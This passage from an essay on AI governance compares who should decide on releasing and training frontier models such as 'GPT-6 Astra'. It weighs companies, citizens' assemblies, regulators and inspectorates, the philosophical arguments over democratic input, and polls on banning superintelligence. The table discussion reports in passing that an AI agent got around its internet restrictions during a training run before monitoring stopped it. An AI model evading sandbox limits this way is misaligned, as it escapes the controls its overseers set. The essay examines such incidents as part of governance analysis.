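OpenAI's existing threshold also leaves the most important judgement to the company. A Critical rating still permits release but requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. OpenAI can also change the rules, and it announced on 18 August, while still assessing Astra, that it would revise them. The revision may well make them stricter, but a rule set by the public would have little force if the company could rewrite it. In their November proposal for industry-wide thresholds, Altman and Brockman conceded that applying shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to OpenAI.

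Some of the six decisions suit rules set in advance better than others. Dividing the gains suits them very well, because a legislature can set a tax rate and officials can collect the money. Default behaviour does too, since the Model Spec is already a set of standing rules. Decisions about release suit them if outsiders choose the tests and decide what counts as a pass.

Rules can settle only part of the question of access. A rule can give hospitals and software maintainers priority access to defensive tools, but someone still has to check each applicant and hear appeals from those who are refused.

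Training is harder to govern because OpenAI learned how capable Astra was only by testing it during development. A rule on training would therefore have to apply at checkpoints. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar check already in place, an alignment test that can block a model before employees use it.

Deciding when to stop requires both advance rules and case-by-case decisions. A rule could require halting any run in which people can no longer monitor the model, but it can't cover dangers that nobody foresaw, so someone also needs the power to stop a particular run. Advance rules also can't settle whether to build AGI at all, because people would have to decide that before writing the rules.

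### How the arrangements compare

The table rates the five arrangements on seven criteria. Each entry is based on a real case, except those marked with an asterisk, which are based on argument alone.

| | Company and its board | Public-input panel | Citizens' assembly | Regulator | International inspectorate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | About 2.5 hours from alert to stop in a September training run | Weeks* | Three weekends in Belgium, plus recruitment | Hours for the June order against Anthropic; about six months for an urgent new drug in the US | Under two months for North Korea, over three years for Iran |
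| Expertise | High: OpenAI's experts proved that Astra could break into a hardened browser | Good on chatbot answers; low on security* | Limited: average quiz scores in Taiwan rose only from 3.5 to 4.0 | Fair: Britain's institute found Astra's simulated attacks, though it has no regulatory powers | High on nuclear material; unknown on AI* |
| Secrecy | Good: OpenAI withheld details of two new flaws while reporting them to the maintainers | Poor* | Poor, unless members accept vetting* | Good, at the public's expense: officials never published the June order | Fair: inspectors keep secrets, but nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open |
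| Cost | Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers at OpenAI | $1 million for OpenAI's ten grants | €19,200 in payments to 60 Belgians, before hotels and staff | $300 million over three years in a US draft bill | Roughly €400 million a year for the IAEA |
| Resistance to capture | Low: staff and Microsoft overcame OpenAI's directors in 2023 | Low: OpenAI chose the prompts and the final changes | Fair: Belgians chose their own themes, but someone from Microsoft sat on the oversight committee | Mixed: Boeing's employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX | Mixed: the most advanced countries have near-permanent seats on the IAEA's board |
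| Power to enforce | High over its own models: OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | None: OpenAI could reject any suggestion | None alone: French ministers and parliament weakened many proposals | High: Anthropic switched off two models | Low: the IAEA cannot shut a reactor |
| Standing with those affected | Low: the public elects none of OpenAI's directors | Low to fair: about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English | Fair to high: Irish voters approved two major recommendations | High among voters, low abroad: the June order targeted foreigners, who had no vote | Wide but indirect: about 180 governments, many of them unelected |

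The company does best on speed and expertise, and worst on standing and resistance to capture. It is slower than one might expect, though. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system took 15 minutes to raise an alert about an agent that had got around its internet restrictions, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that its teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert as false within 30 minutes, though this alert may not have had top priority. Even two and a half hours is far quicker than any outside body could reliably manage.

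Cost is probably the least important row in the table, because even an inspectorate would cost very little compared with OpenAI's infrastructure commitments. The entries for inspectorates are the least reliable, because they are based on nuclear inspection.

### Should experts decide?

The last row matters only if the people a decision affects are owed a say in it. Some philosophers think competence matters more. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions imposed on them incompetently or in bad faith. A defendant could rightly object to a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can object to an ignorant electorate for the same reason. Applied to Astra, this would mean people who can't tell a serious software flaw from a trivial one should not decide whether to release a model that finds such flaws.

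The usual reply, which the philosopher David Estlund developed in *Democratic Authority* (2008), is that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. OpenAI's security team knew more than anyone about what Astra could do, but it had no special knowledge of how much risk a hospital in Kenya should bear so that programmers in California could work faster. Reasonable people also disagree about who the experts on that question would be.

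The most direct attack on public participation in AI comes from Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who published *Against "Democratizing AI"* in 2023. He makes five objections:

1. AI in general does not create the kind of demand for legitimacy that only democratic participation could meet.
2. Participation would duplicate existing institutions, such as legislatures, courts and agencies.
3. It takes time and money, and this leads to new injustices.
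4. Participants tend to overlook some moral problems and can create others.
5. It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

The third objection is well supported, since most panels and assemblies on AI have over-represented people who already know or like the technology. The fourth is also plausible, since a panel on Astra might have thought hard about ChatGPT users and forgotten the volunteers who maintain the software that Astra could attack.

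The first two objections are weaker for frontier models than for the more ordinary AI systems that Himmelreich mainly had in mind. A model skilled at cyberattacks threatens people who never agreed to use it, and the power to impose risks on strangers does seem to need some justification to them. A public decision on Astra also would not have duplicated an existing one, because no American law required anyone outside OpenAI to approve the release.

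Himmelreich wants to make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic, and he does not conclude that companies should decide. He therefore disagrees with supporters of shared governance mostly about method. He would probably prefer a well-run regulator to either OpenAI or a citizens' assembly.

There are two separate arguments on the other side, one about fairness and one about accuracy. The fairness argument rests on the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, because we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know what the options are. Many philosophers consider that a reason to reject the principle. But it is fairly accurate to say that a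 model that could help someone break into power grids affects almost everyone. The principle leaves open how much say each person should get, and a nurse in a hospital that is an easy target may deserve more than someone who has no computer.

The argument from accuracy is that large and varied groups often judge better than experts. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, defends it in *Democratic Reason* (2013). One of her sources is the Condorcet jury theorem. If *n* people each have a probability *p* of being right, independently of one another, the probability that a majority is right is

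> P = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. With 101 people who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. An expert who is right 80% of the time would do slightly worse. But if each person is right only 45% of the time, the majority is *wrong* about 84% of the time. Independence matters as well, because 101 people who all heard the same misleading speaker may be little better than one.

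Landemore relies more on the value of different ways of thinking. She draws on a model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who in 2004 simulated problem-solvers searching for the highest point on a numerical landscape. Groups of randomly chosen solvers tended to beat groups of the best individual solvers, because the best all searched in similar ways and got stuck in the same places. Critics, notably the mathematician Abigail Thompson, have objected that the mathematics behind the result is much less impressive than its reputation suggests. The solvers in the model also all agree on which point is higher, whereas people disagree about what a good outcome for AI would be.

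These results give some support to including hospital managers, software volunteers and others alongside the engineers, since they might notice harms the engineers miss. The results do not show that a random group would have assessed Astra better than OpenAI did. Nobody has tested this, though it would be fairly easy to give an assembly and a panel of experts the same evidence about several past models, then compare their predictions with what happened.

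### Nobody asked whether to build AGI

A developer could adopt every arrangement in the table without ever asking the public whether it should build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that any legitimate democratic process would start with that question. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just written that AI must "be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely replied that companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether it should exist, and that Amodei had already made the main decision for everyone else.

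His best evidence is about timing. In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments could contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. In September, he told CBS that some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments might be the right direction, but that it would be "the work of years". Amodei has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, the public would get a say only after the most important decisions had been made. Amodei did caution CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

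Companies can also reply that nobody voted on the car or the internet, and that few inventions would survive if everyone had to consent to them first. This is a fair point about most technologies, but it is less convincing when the people building one say it might kill everyone. Lovely asks what we would think of an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

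In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) says more about how people could refuse. He is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks we can get most of the benefits from tools that lack at least one of the three. To prevent the combination, he wants legal limits on the computing power used to train and run models, strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems, and tighter regulation as risk increases. He does not rule out superintelligence forever, but thinks it should be built only if "humanity as a whole" deliberately chooses it.

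In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Requiring buy-in means the public could refuse even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. The statement doesn't specify which public would have to agree, or whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament would count.

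Some American politicians have since taken similar positions. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### What people tell pollsters

Lovely also claims that people would reject AGI if anyone asked them. The polls partly support him, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

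The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the weeks before its statement. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development to continue quickly and without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would never accept superhuman AI and people who would accept it if it were proven safe and controllable, so we can't tell from it how many would vote for a permanent ban. And "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with, especially when the question does not mention what people would give up by waiting.

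In September 2023, YouGov polled about 1,100 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Asked more bluntly whether regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, about 63% said yes. The two results are close despite the different wording, so a single loaded phrase is less likely to have produced them. But campaigners for stricter rules commissioned both surveys.

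In 2025 Gallup, which does not campaign on AI, asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or let AI develop as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose faster development. This shows that most Americans will accept some delay, but the poll did not measure how much.

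AI experts and the public differ widely over AI's likely effects, but most people in both groups want more control over how it is used in their own lives. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In the same survey, 57% of the experts and 55% of the public wanted more control.

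The sampling error is small, about 2 points for 64% of 2,000 people. More importantly, the pollsters asked only Americans, and asked about a technology that did not yet exist. They also asked before the incidents of summer 2026, which may well have made people more cautious. A citizens' assembly that heard from both sides before voting would give a better idea of what people would choose after thinking about it.

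### Whether refusal is possible

Developers mostly reply that a public refusal would not work. In 2023, for example, OpenAI warned that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce limits through the chip supply chain instead. He is probably right about the largest training runs for the next few years, but OpenAI's argument will get stronger if training keeps getting more efficient.

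Belief in inevitability may be weakening inside the industry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged companies in November 2026 to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies long-term futures, described a "silent consensus" in AI that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball differs from Lovely in that he wants to avoid that outcome without giving up advanced AI, but both reject the argument that nobody needs to choose an outcome because it will happen anyway.

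The other common reply is that a company or country that stops will let someone less careful take the lead. OpenAI's complaint about what it lost through its September pause is some evidence for this. The company also wrote that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A vote in one country would have the same weakness because it would not bind developers elsewhere.

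This argument counts strongly against stopping alone but only weakly against asking the public, who could vote for a conditional policy, such as a pause that begins when the other leading countries agree to one and ends if inspectors catch someone cheating. Every leading developer can also use the argument to justify continuing, and if each waits for the others to stop, they may all carry on even though they would all prefer to slow down. Only governments can bind them all to a limit.

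Ball's work suggests that the public should not wait too long to insist on a choice. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views rather than the company's, he describes how competition could push owners and managers to leave decisions to machines if human involvement only slowed their businesses down. In *These Parchment Barriers*, he makes a similar argument about governments. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres can supply the revenue, a government may no longer need most people's consent. If the public voted against superintelligence at that point, it might have no way to enforce the decision.
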